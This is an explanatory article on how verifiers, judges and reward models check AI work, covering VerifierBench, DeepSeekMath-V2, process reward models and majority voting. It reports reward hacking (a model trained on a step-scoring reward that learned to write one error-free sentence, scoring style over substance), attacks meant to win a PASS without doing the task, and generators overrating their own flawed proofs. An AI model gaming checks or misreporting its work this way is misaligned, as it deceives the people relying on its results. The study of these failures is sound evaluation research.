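Developers want far more tasks than people can write tests for, so they have begun letting agents write the verifiers. Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench to measure how well this works. An agent receives the same description and environment as a solver, but no reference solution. It writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any candidate solution, and may test it on its own candidates. Yin and colleagues then run the finished program on hidden candidates. The benchmark has 4,993 of these, across 222 tasks taken from six existing benchmarks.

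| Hidden candidates | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | PASS |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | PASS |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | FAIL |
| Attacks on the verifier | 798 | FAIL |

The valid variants include 840 cosmetic changes and 504 different ways of doing the task. Ordinary errors include unfinished work and solutions with one wrong value. The attacks are attempts to get a PASS without doing the task.

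These candidates are useful only if their labels are right. Yin and colleagues therefore put the candidates and the source benchmarks' own verifiers through six checks:

1. Run the source verifier on every candidate, and investigate any verdict that differs from the intended label.
2. Run it again from the same starting state to confirm that its verdicts don't change.
3. Link every recorded verdict to the exact version of the candidate and verifier that produced it.
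4. Look for candidates that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
5. Confirm that the candidates would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. Alter one check in the verifier and confirm that at least one candidate then gets a different verdict. This is called mutation testing.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Another five were function-calling tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the rules on default values. The last three were SWE-bench tasks whose scoring program misread test output and gave full credit to an empty report.

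VerifierBench's main score is 100 times J. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 in a common harness, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. GPT-6 Astra came first, and its verifiers accepted 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejected 94.6 percent of invalid ones. Every model was better at rejecting than at accepting, with verifiers that accepted 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid ones. A missing verdict counts as wrong in both rates, but most of the valid solutions that were not accepted received an explicit FAIL.

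The gap depends on the type of task:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which functions the solver called, with which arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 0.65 |
| The solver's actions and their effects, such as changes to a database | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 0.13 |
| A change to a program's code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 0.31 |

The rates are averages over the 19 models. A likely reason for the pattern is that a request for particular function calls leaves few choices, while a solver can repair a program or serve a customer in many ways. The three groups also come from different benchmarks, so other differences may contribute.

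The harness also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the highest of all 36 combinations of model and harness, when it ran in Claude Code. GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. Each combination ran once per task, so small differences between scores mean little.

A verifier's resistance to attacks is a poor guide to its quality, because a verifier that rejects everything also resists every attack. On the code tasks, verifiers from 17 models accepted practically none of the attacks, yet these models' J ranged from −0.26 to 0.77.

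### Verifiers that reject everything

Many of the verifiers returned FAIL for every candidate of their task, valid or not. Yin and colleagues examined detailed records for nine models and found that 88 to 96 percent of each model's false rejections came from these verifiers. Such a verifier has a J of 0.

In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra, 123 accepted every valid solution, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. Of those 76, 75 rejected every solution, valid or invalid, and caused 551 of the batch's 587 false rejections. Over all 222 tasks, the true positive rate was 64 percent and the true negative rate 95 percent, for a J of 0.59. Without those 75, the rates were about 97 and 92 percent, for a J of 0.89. The batch was therefore mostly a mixture of good verifiers and useless ones, which the averages don't show. Anyone with one correct solution to each task can find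 the useless verifiers by running each on its task's solution.

GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a verifier for a banking task in which a customer-service agent had to submit a customer's card application and record the reason for closing an account. The verifier was supposed to reject agents that made unrelated changes, so it rejected any run that used a tool outside a list of allowed tools. The list left out a read-only query that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task's public tool list includes it. All nine valid hidden candidates made this query, and the verifier rejected every one for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without replaying its actions. Comparing the database before and after each run would have caught unrelated changes without penalising a harmless lookup.

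### Why the agents' own tests missed the fault

The agent in the banking task wrote a test candidate that it expected to pass, but the candidate didn't use the missing query, so it couldn't have revealed the fault. The test failed because the agent had used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment and the verifier could not replay the candidate's actions. The agent acknowledged in its final message that it had not finished testing, and it delivered the verifier without ever having seen it accept anything.

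Yin and colleagues found that 16 verifiers rejected correct candidates because they checked for conditions that the task didn't require. Eight of these, like the verifier for the banking task, had never accepted a complete candidate during testing. Raising the model's reasoning effort made it more likely to run out of executions. In the common harness, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its allowance on four of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort, while its overall score rose by only half a point.

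The other eight verifiers had passed their tests. One was for a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. It rejected any solution that edited a file named "\_\_init\_\_.py", although the task allowed edits to ordinary source files and some of Django's source files have that name. The verifier accepted the agent's own correct solution, which edited "query.py", but rejected all four valid hidden candidates because each edited an "\_\_init\_\_.py" file. In a different harness, the same model wrote a verifier for this bug that protected only the test files. That verifier accepted all four valid candidates and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

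More tests of the same sort would not have helped. The agent wrote both the verifier and the tests around one solution, so every solution it tried satisfied the unnecessary condition. Invalid candidates don't expose such a condition either, because the verifier may reject them for the wrong reason. Yin and colleagues picked these 16 verifiers to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each pattern is.

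### A procedure for writing a verifier

The following steps apply these lessons to the function that returns repeated words. Assume that the description now says that capital letters don't matter.

1. Separate requirements from free choices. The output must contain every repeated word and no other word. The order is free.
2. Use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong. Here that means comparing the words as sets, ignoring order and capitals.
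3. Work out the expected result independently of the candidate, for instance by making a text with known repeated words.
4. Confirm that a complete, correct function passes.
5. Try valid variants, such as functions that return the words in a different order.
6. Alter the verifier to see whether the tests notice. If removing the condition "no other word" changes none of the verdicts, add a test candidate that returns every word in the text.

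Nobody has tested this whole procedure, and Yin and colleagues did not test their own recommendations, which overlap with it. The closest experiment is by Zhang, Bai and colleagues. Their harness, Veritas, gives a coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will see, a library of rules from fields such as banking and air travel, and nine principles for writing verifiers. The principles include judging outcomes and avoiding needlessly strict comparisons.

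They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, counting a missing verdict as wrong. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, Veritas scored 0.787. It scored 0.250 without the nine principles, while the same agent with none of the three additions scored 0.563. With more information but no principles, the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct candidates. The experiment removed all nine principles at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter. The drop from removing them is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was as high as 0.083. The best of the seven other harnesses scored 0.726, so Veritas's lead of 0.061 is small enough to fall within that variation.

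#### Requirements and free choices

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a verifier back to the task description, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment. A condition with no such source is a free choice, and the verifier shouldn't check it. The list of allowed tools in the banking task would have failed this test.

But some requirements are missing from the description. In one τ²-bench task, an airline customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy allows her one free bag, but the agent that writes the verifier can't see the policy. Claude Code on its own looked through earlier bookings, found no bags on any basic-economy ticket, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags, so it rejected the correct booking. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a library rule from another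 task that based the allowance on membership, and it required one bag. This was still partly a guess, because the rule was about ordinary economy tickets.

#### The weakest comparison that works

One of the nine principles forbids checking for exact equality unless the task explicitly requires an exact match. For example, a verifier may test the type of an error, but not the wording of its message. Zhang, Bai and colleagues added this principle after it improved agreement on a set of validation tasks, though they did not test the improvement for statistical significance. Veritas's verifiers were still too strict on Terminal-Bench, where they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this shortfall.

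A comparison can also be too weak. In another banking task, a correct agent checks the customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. One harness's verifier accepted either that record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave them, so it passed a run with no recorded identity check. Veritas's verifier required the record and rejected that run. A verifier should rely on the final state when that is enough to determine whether a requirement is met, because an agent can more easily claim to have done something than produce the right database.

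#### Expected results without guessing

A verifier can sometimes create a problem with a known answer. One science task is to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. A plain agent's verifier tested only whether the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's verifier altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points and required the program to locate each to within 3 centimetres. The placeholder was 5.7 centimetres off, while the reference solution found all three.

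If the verifier's author can't work out the answer, guessing is worse than leaving it unchecked. In one biology task, the solver must find which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature. The verifiers from two companies' own harnesses required an exact match with a guessed answer, and both guesses were wrong, so the verifiers rejected the reference solution. Veritas's verifiers checked the format and whether each position held cysteine, the amino acid that had the feature in every training example. Their verdicts were right on all seven test candidates, but the test was easy because the six wrong candidates had a missing or damaged answer file. A correctly formatted list of the wrong cysteines would also have passed, so a PASS is only partial evidence that the answer is correct.

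#### Seeing a correct solution pass

Two verifiers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for the same shopping task, exchanging a pair of earbuds, show why a verifier has to be run on a real solution. Both compared the final database with the expected one. In Claude Code, the model carried out the correct exchange and saved the resulting database. In the common harness, it wrote down the actions it expected but never ran them successfully. The Claude Code verifier accepted all nine valid solutions, while the one from the common harness accepted none. Both rejected all eight invalid solutions. Yin and colleagues advise agents to save part of their execution allowance for running the verifier on a real solution, and to record a blocked test as unfinished, not as evidence that the candidate is wrong.

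If every agent fails a task, its author may not know whether the task is hard or the verifier is unfair. Bercovich suggests temporarily adding the method and some hints to the description. If an agent now passes, the difficulty lay in finding the method. If they all still fail, the author should examine the verifier more closely.

#### Variants from someone else

Useful variants change something the task leaves free. In a task about DNA analysis, a setting called "mutation_type" is optional and defaults to "insertion", so leaving it out means the same as writing "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a verifier that treated a missing setting as empty and rejected four of nine valid candidates. The model's tests did not reveal this error because all the correct candidates in them included the setting.

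A model that didn't write the verifier may be better at thinking of such variants. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. Having a separate model review the work raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on a set of Terminal-Bench tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on problems from SWE-bench Verified, and increased the total cost by at most 25 percent. The most effective way of making agents recheck their own work raised accuracy by 6.0 and 6.2 points, but increased the cost by about 50 percent compared with no check.

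In one case, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in log files, and it passed the agent's own tests. The reviewing model then tried a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed that date, and the agent fixed the pattern. This experiment was about checking solutions, so it supports outside review of verifiers only by analogy. People can also find variants by reading what different agents try. Bercovich describes this as a process of discovery, because a task's author rarely foresees every valid approach.

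#### Altering the verifier and the solution

For VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues made 1,410 alterations to the source verifiers, such as removing a required condition, and confirmed that the test candidates exposed every one. If an alteration changes no verdict, either the test candidates don't exercise the altered condition or another condition already covers it. This method, called mutation testing, can't reveal a requirement that the verifier never checked.

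To find out whether a verifier accepts wrong solutions, its author can test it on near misses, which are correct solutions with a step removed or a value changed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did this for 146 tasks from τ²-bench. The official verifiers rejected every near miss on 89 tasks. On another 33, they accepted at least one and rejected only about half on average. On 23 of the remaining tasks, an agent that did nothing would have received full marks, because the correct response was to leave the database unchanged and the verifier checked nothing else.

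To guard against deliberate attacks, the verifier should also run where the candidate can't modify it, and it shouldn't rely on the candidate's own report of success.

In the six benchmarks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited, the official verifiers were more often too lenient than too strict. Verifiers written by agents were more often too strict, so testing them with valid variants is more urgent than testing them with near misses. Human-written tests need both, because OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench benchmarks found many that were too strict.

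## Models that read a solution and look for errors

A proof in ordinary prose can't be run and has no final answer to compare, so a person or a model has to read it. A model judge can do this from a prompt containing only the problem, the proof and instructions on what counts as an error, and it returns a verdict. The judge has to decide whether each claim is true without a reference answer, so it is more likely to make mistakes than when it has one.

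### Scores and written-out checks

Some judges, like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021, return only an estimate of the chance that a solution is right. Developers train them on solutions labelled right or wrong. Scoring takes little compute because the model reads the solution once and writes nothing, but the user has to choose a cut-off. With a higher cut-off, the judge accepts fewer wrong solutions but also rejects more correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

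Other judges write out their check before they give a verdict. They may redo a calculation, try a counterexample or name the step that fails. This takes more computation than giving only a score such as 0.3, but it shows the reader where the suspected error is. A reader can confirm or refute a remark such as "step 4 divides by x, which may be zero" in seconds.

Having a judge write out its reasoning has drawbacks too. A misleading candidate answer can steer that reasoning, as Huang and colleagues found for judges that compare answers. A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a faulty proof because of an error that isn't in it.

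### A correct answer from faulty steps

A concert ticket costs 40 dollars. Mr. Benson buys 12 and gets 5 percent off every ticket beyond the tenth. How much does he pay? The full price is 480 dollars, and he saves 2 dollars on each of two tickets, so he pays 476. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), a paper on checking reasoning with prompted models, shows a solution that gets there in a strange way:

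| Step | Claim | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another customer paid 400 dollars for ten tickets | True but irrelevant |
| 2 | Mr. Benson's full price is 480 dollars | None |
| 3 | His discount is 2 dollars per ticket, 4 in total | None |
| 4 | His discount is 0.02 dollars per ticket | Contradicts step 3 |
| 5 | 480 − 2 × 2 = 478 | Wrong arithmetic |
| 6 | He pays 476 dollars | Doesn't follow from step 5 |

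A verifier that compares final answers accepts this solution, but a judge that reads the steps should reject it at step 4, or at step 1 if its instructions require every step to be relevant. The verifier's acceptance is an error if ground truth means correct reasoning rather than a correct answer.

Scoring verifiers on whether they identify sound reasoning, rather than correct final answers, can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose that out of 100 candidate solutions, 60 reach the right answer by sound reasoning, 10 reach it through a faulty step, and 30 have a wrong answer. A strict verifier accepts only the 60, and a lenient one accepts only the 70 with the right answer. Scored on final answers, the lenient verifier is 100% accurate and the strict one 90%. Scored on reasoning, these figures swap.

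| Judge | J if only the answer counts | J if the reasoning counts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.86 | 1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0.75 |

The strict judge falsely rejected 10 of 70 correct candidates if only the answer counts, but if the reasoning counts too, the lenient judge falsely accepted 10 of 40 wrong ones.

A proof problem states the conclusion, so only the reasoning needs to be checked. If the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, every candidate solution ends with that statement. A solution that only tests n = 1, 2 and 3 before stating the conclusion hasn't proved it, even though the conclusion is true.

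### Judging each step

A judge can give one verdict on the whole solution or a verdict on each step. A model that scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it, is called a process reward model (PRM). It locates the error, but labelling so many steps is expensive and difficult. Step-level training became prominent in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a verifier on people's judgements of individual steps. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the labels in the project's dataset, PRM800K, are wrong.

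The step verdicts then have to be combined. The obvious rule is to accept a solution only if every step passes, but the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution then grows with the number of steps. If a judge wrongly objects to 1 percent of valid steps, independently of each other, it rejects about 10 percent of correct ten-step solutions and 63 percent of correct hundred-step solutions. *General Purpose Verification* uses a milder rule, the geometric mean of the step scores, so that a single low score doesn't always lead to rejection.

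That project needed no special training. It asked Falcon-40B, an open-weight model from 2023, whether each step was relevant and whether it contradicted earlier ones. To check arithmetic, the model extracted the formulas and a program computed them. The system then chose the best of 40 solutions to each problem, using these checks and the probability the model assigned to the text. On GSM8K, the collection of school exercises, this raised accuracy from 29.2 percent for a random solution to 45.9 percent. Choosing by probability alone gave 40.5 percent, so the checks added about five points. On three of the nine datasets, choosing by probability alone worked better.

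A solution can have no wrong steps and still not solve the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward. This process reward model looks for the first error, so they used a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mathematical error. A step-level judge therefore also needs a check that the solution reaches an answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a related weakness, in which models earn reward by adding wordy steps with little content.

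### Training a model to criticise proofs

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues questioned whether language models could improve their answers by evaluating them without outside feedback. *General Purpose Verification* reports the same difficulty in its preliminary work, so its system generated new solutions instead of asking the model to repair old ones. Reasoning models have since become much better at correcting themselves as they work, and developers have begun to train models specifically to find errors.

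*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. For training, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of competition problems. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, provided it kept to the required format.

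This reward has a loophole because it depends only on the score, not on the list of problems. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it should prove. A verifier that gives it 0 for an algebra error that doesn't exist still gets the full reward.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. The meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score with an invented reason earns little reward. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The rise by itself is weak evidence that the reports improved, because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the ratings.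 The verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates too highly.

DeepSeek used the verifier to train a proof generator, and a familiar problem returned. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The self-assessment earns its share by matching the verifier's score and describing the proof's problems accurately. If the meta-verifier gives full marks to the description, the rewards are:

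| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for denying it, but a correct proof gets a much higher reward than either. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing the problems before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and labelling new proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels in the last two rounds of training with an automatic procedure:

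1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the problem is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave, that becomes its label.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that the meta-verification confirms, the label is 1.
5. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

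The procedure relies on two observations. Running more analyses raises the chance that at least one finds a real flaw, and confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

For the hardest problems, the finished system revised its proofs until one passed 64 analyses in a row or it reached 16 rounds of revision. If each analysis had an independent 20 percent chance of detecting a particular flaw, all 64 would miss it less than once in a million times. But the same model produces all the analyses, so running more of them won't reveal a flaw that the model never detects.

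Mathematicians graded the best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and counted 20 as fully solved. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and the system typically identified real flaws in its proofs of the others. This is better evidence than the ratings, though it covers only 24 problems. On Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition, the system scored 118 out of 120 points, while the best human participant scored 90.

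### Finding errors in economics papers

In *Verifying the Verifiers* (University of Zurich, September 2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested how well language models find errors in economics papers about the effects of government policies. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, too many for skilled economists to review.

The study first classified the errors that such a paper can contain, then measured how often 80 combinations of model and settings detected them. The main test used papers with a single known error. Early reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, detected around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models detected about five out of six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99 percent. Over a year, the lowest price of detecting half the errors fell by a factor of about 90.

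Detection was less reliable when a paper contained more than one error. The models' confidence scores were too inaccurate to be used to decide when a person could safely skip the review. Some errors cannot be detected from the text alone. If a paper reports that it used census data and found an effect of 15 percentage points, the verifier needs the data and the code to confirm either claim.

The 99 percent figure doesn't measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, with an expert to settle the cases. They measured it for Codex 5.5 at high effort, which had the best detection rate when they selected it, but a different model reached 99 percent.

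To see why precision matters, suppose a verifier reads 100 papers with one error each. It finds 99 of the errors and also reports four false ones per paper. Only 99 of its 499 reports are real, or 20 percent. In a post on its code reviewer, OpenAI gives a formula for whether such reports are worth having:

value of a report = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

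If an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes, checking an error report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20, a report saves time on average only if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being correct. The average report loses six minutes at 20 percent and saves 18 at 40 percent.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

To measure a verifier's detection rate, researchers need to know about every error in the test papers, including those the verifier misses, so they usually plant the errors themselves. With natural errors, precision is easier to measure than detection rate, because an expert can check each reported error without knowing what else is wrong with the paper.

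A planted error may leave traces that a natural one doesn't. Suppose an economist reads a column of incomes as dollars when it is in thousands of dollars. The tables, graphs and conclusion will be consistent with the mistake, and only someone who opens the data can find it. If a researcher instead changes one income in the text of a finished paper, the tables will contradict it. A verifier can then find the error by comparing two numbers, without knowing any economics. Researchers can reduce this difference by planting the error in the data or code and regenerating the whole paper.

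Natural errors have also survived the author's own checks, which tend to remove the obvious ones. Planted errors usually come from a list of types, and if the verifier searches for the same types, the test shows little about how well it finds errors that nobody listed. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that their classification covers every error, and they limit their results to the errors it defines.

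Natural errors could also be easier to detect than planted ones, since AI-generated papers may contain cruder blunders than any planted error. But a high detection rate on artificial errors should not be assumed to hold for natural ones without a test. The same applies to AceMath-7B-RM's 2.0 percent false positive rate, because the wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted.

### Scores that partly reward style

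A scoring model learns from labelled solutions, so anything that tends to accompany correct solutions can raise the score it gives, including a confident tone or a familiar layout. Tiwari and colleagues measured this with a second process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using Skywork's scores as the reward. They then had it solve problems from AIME 2025 and had the solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics.

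| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43 percent) of that gain. Rephrasing should not affect a gain that comes from better mathematics, so part of the gain probably came from something else.

The other 57 percent, which survived rephrasing, wasn't necessarily better mathematics either. On the training problems, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent. Much of it must therefore have been elaborate working that still led to wrong answers.

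Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed their scores. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it, the average score fell by only 0.02 for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork and by 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Ordinary solutions rarely contain the phrases that raise the score most, whereas a model learns to find and repeat them during training. The comparison is weaker because the two experiments used different versions of Skywork. The 43 percent figure also comes from a single small scoring model, and without rephrased solutions from before training, it's unclear how much of the drop came from the rephrasing itself.

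Other tests suggest that these models' scores depend too little on the question. Deleting the question lowered the average score by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. The small drops are partly reasonable, because a solution often restates the question. But inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered Skywork's average score by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for Qwen.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five step-scoring models on 4,687 solutions that had been changed in ways that shouldn't affect correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most prone to inflated scores when the changes were to the steps, with an inflation rate of 47.6 percent. So a model can be insensitive to rephrasing and still react to other irrelevant changes.

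### When a solver revises against the verdicts

A verifier can be reliable on typical solutions and still fail when a solver uses its verdicts to search for one that passes. Balcan, Blum and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Their verifier reads the problem and the steps so far, and returns YES if the latest step follows from what came before and NO otherwise. It accepts a solution if every step gets a YES, and the first NO shows where the error is.

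Suppose the verifier learns from solutions drawn at random from some source, each with its first faulty step marked. The counting argument for rules that fit worked examples also applies here, if |H| is the number of possible verifiers and one of them is perfect. A verifier that makes no mistakes on enough of these solutions will very probably make few on new ones from the same source. The number of solutions needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|.

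The guarantee covers one verdict on one typical solution. Two problems arise when a solver gets a NO at step 5, replaces that step, and resubmits until the verifier accepts.

The solver can make many attempts. If the checker has a 1 percent chance of accepting each faulty attempt, independently of the others, it has about a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one of 100.

Second, the revised solutions are no longer typical. Suppose a verifier catches every error except division by zero, which occurs in one of every 1,000 typical solutions. Its error rate on typical solutions is only 0.1 percent. But a solver that cannot find a valid proof will have every other faulty step rejected, and may eventually try dividing by zero, which the verifier will accept. Retraining the verifier on new proofs, as DeepSeek did, can remove such weaknesses as they appear, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

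Balcan and colleagues define a stronger goal, which they call a trustable verifier. On most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, however the solver arrived at it. It must also accept some correct solutions. On those problems, a solver can safely revise a solution until the verifier accepts it, because the verifier accepts only correct solutions.

Such a verifier can be learned from a modest number of problems if each problem has only a few approved solutions, the training data lists them all, and the set of possible steps is finite. Any departure from the approved solutions is then an example to reject. The number of problems needed again grows with the logarithm of |H|.

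Learning a verifier is much harder when a problem has many correct solutions and the training data shows only one of them, chosen at random. A step that departs from the example may be an error or just another valid approach. One safe method is to accept a solution only if every verifier that fits the training data would accept it. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to accept most correct solutions as well grows in proportion to |H|, the number of possible verifiers, rather than its logarithm. For 10,000 possible verifiers, that factor is 10,000 instead of about 9.

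A trustable verifier's guarantee holds however the solver reasons, but only for problems from the same source as the training problems. A verifier trained on algebra problems, for example, has no guarantee for geometry.

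## Agreement and consistency when there is no reference

If nobody knows the correct answer and no judge can reliably recognise it, a verifier can still compare candidate answers with each other. It can look for agreement among many answers to one question, or test whether the answers to related questions are consistent.

### Majority voting

A generator answers the same question many times, with some randomness so its answers can differ. A program groups the answers and returns the most common one. Researchers call this majority voting, even when the winning answer has fewer than half the votes.

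The idea goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. For example, if nine independent voters are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

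On a question with many possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes. Suppose only 30 of 100 attempts are correct, but no wrong answer gets more than ten votes. The correct answer then wins. If 40 attempts make the same mistake, their wrong answer wins instead.

Drawing more samples makes a majority vote less accurate when the most probable answer is wrong. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A majority vote is then right 27 percent of the time with nine samples and about 2 percent of the time with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from bad luck, where the correct answer is the most probable one but loses the vote in a small sample. Drawing more samples helps only in the second case.

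### How often models share their errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label among 100 people served as ground truth.

For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes for k judges:

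effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2, meaning that the average of their votes varies as much as the average of 2.2 independent votes would. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with an expected rate of roughly 0.02 percent for independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

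Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the judges had to pick the better of two responses. That task has clearer right answers, and the panel was 92.7 percent accurate on it. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be less correlated.

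Vision models share errors too. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, gave three small models 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers across questions, so that only chance could produce a match, the figure was 26 to 27 percent. Faulty answer keys probably account for some of the matches, since two models that both choose the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

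There is even less reason to treat repeated samples from a single model as independent. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and examined the questions on which all eight agreed.

| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
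| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The model does little better than guessing on MedXpertQA's expert-level questions. An error learned in training affects all eight samples, so unanimous answers on these questions are mostly wrong. A model trained for medical reasoning was wrong on only 6.2 percent of its unanimous MedQA answers.

Wang and colleagues tried to identify wrong answers by searching for documents that supported a different option and asking the model again. In one version of the test on MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. Asking again with these documents changed the majority answer in 12.0 percent of the wrong cases (12 answers) and 3.6 percent of the correct ones (about 23). Among the answers that did not change, 12.4 percent were wrong, only slightly below the original 13.4 percent. A combined score,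 which also measured whether the eight explanations supported each other, was more useful. It let the system answer 55 percent of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0 percent and leave the rest to a clinician.

### Training on majority answers

Developers can also use the majority answer as a label for training. *TTRL* (2025) describes a method that does this on the benchmark questions themselves, without their answer keys. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

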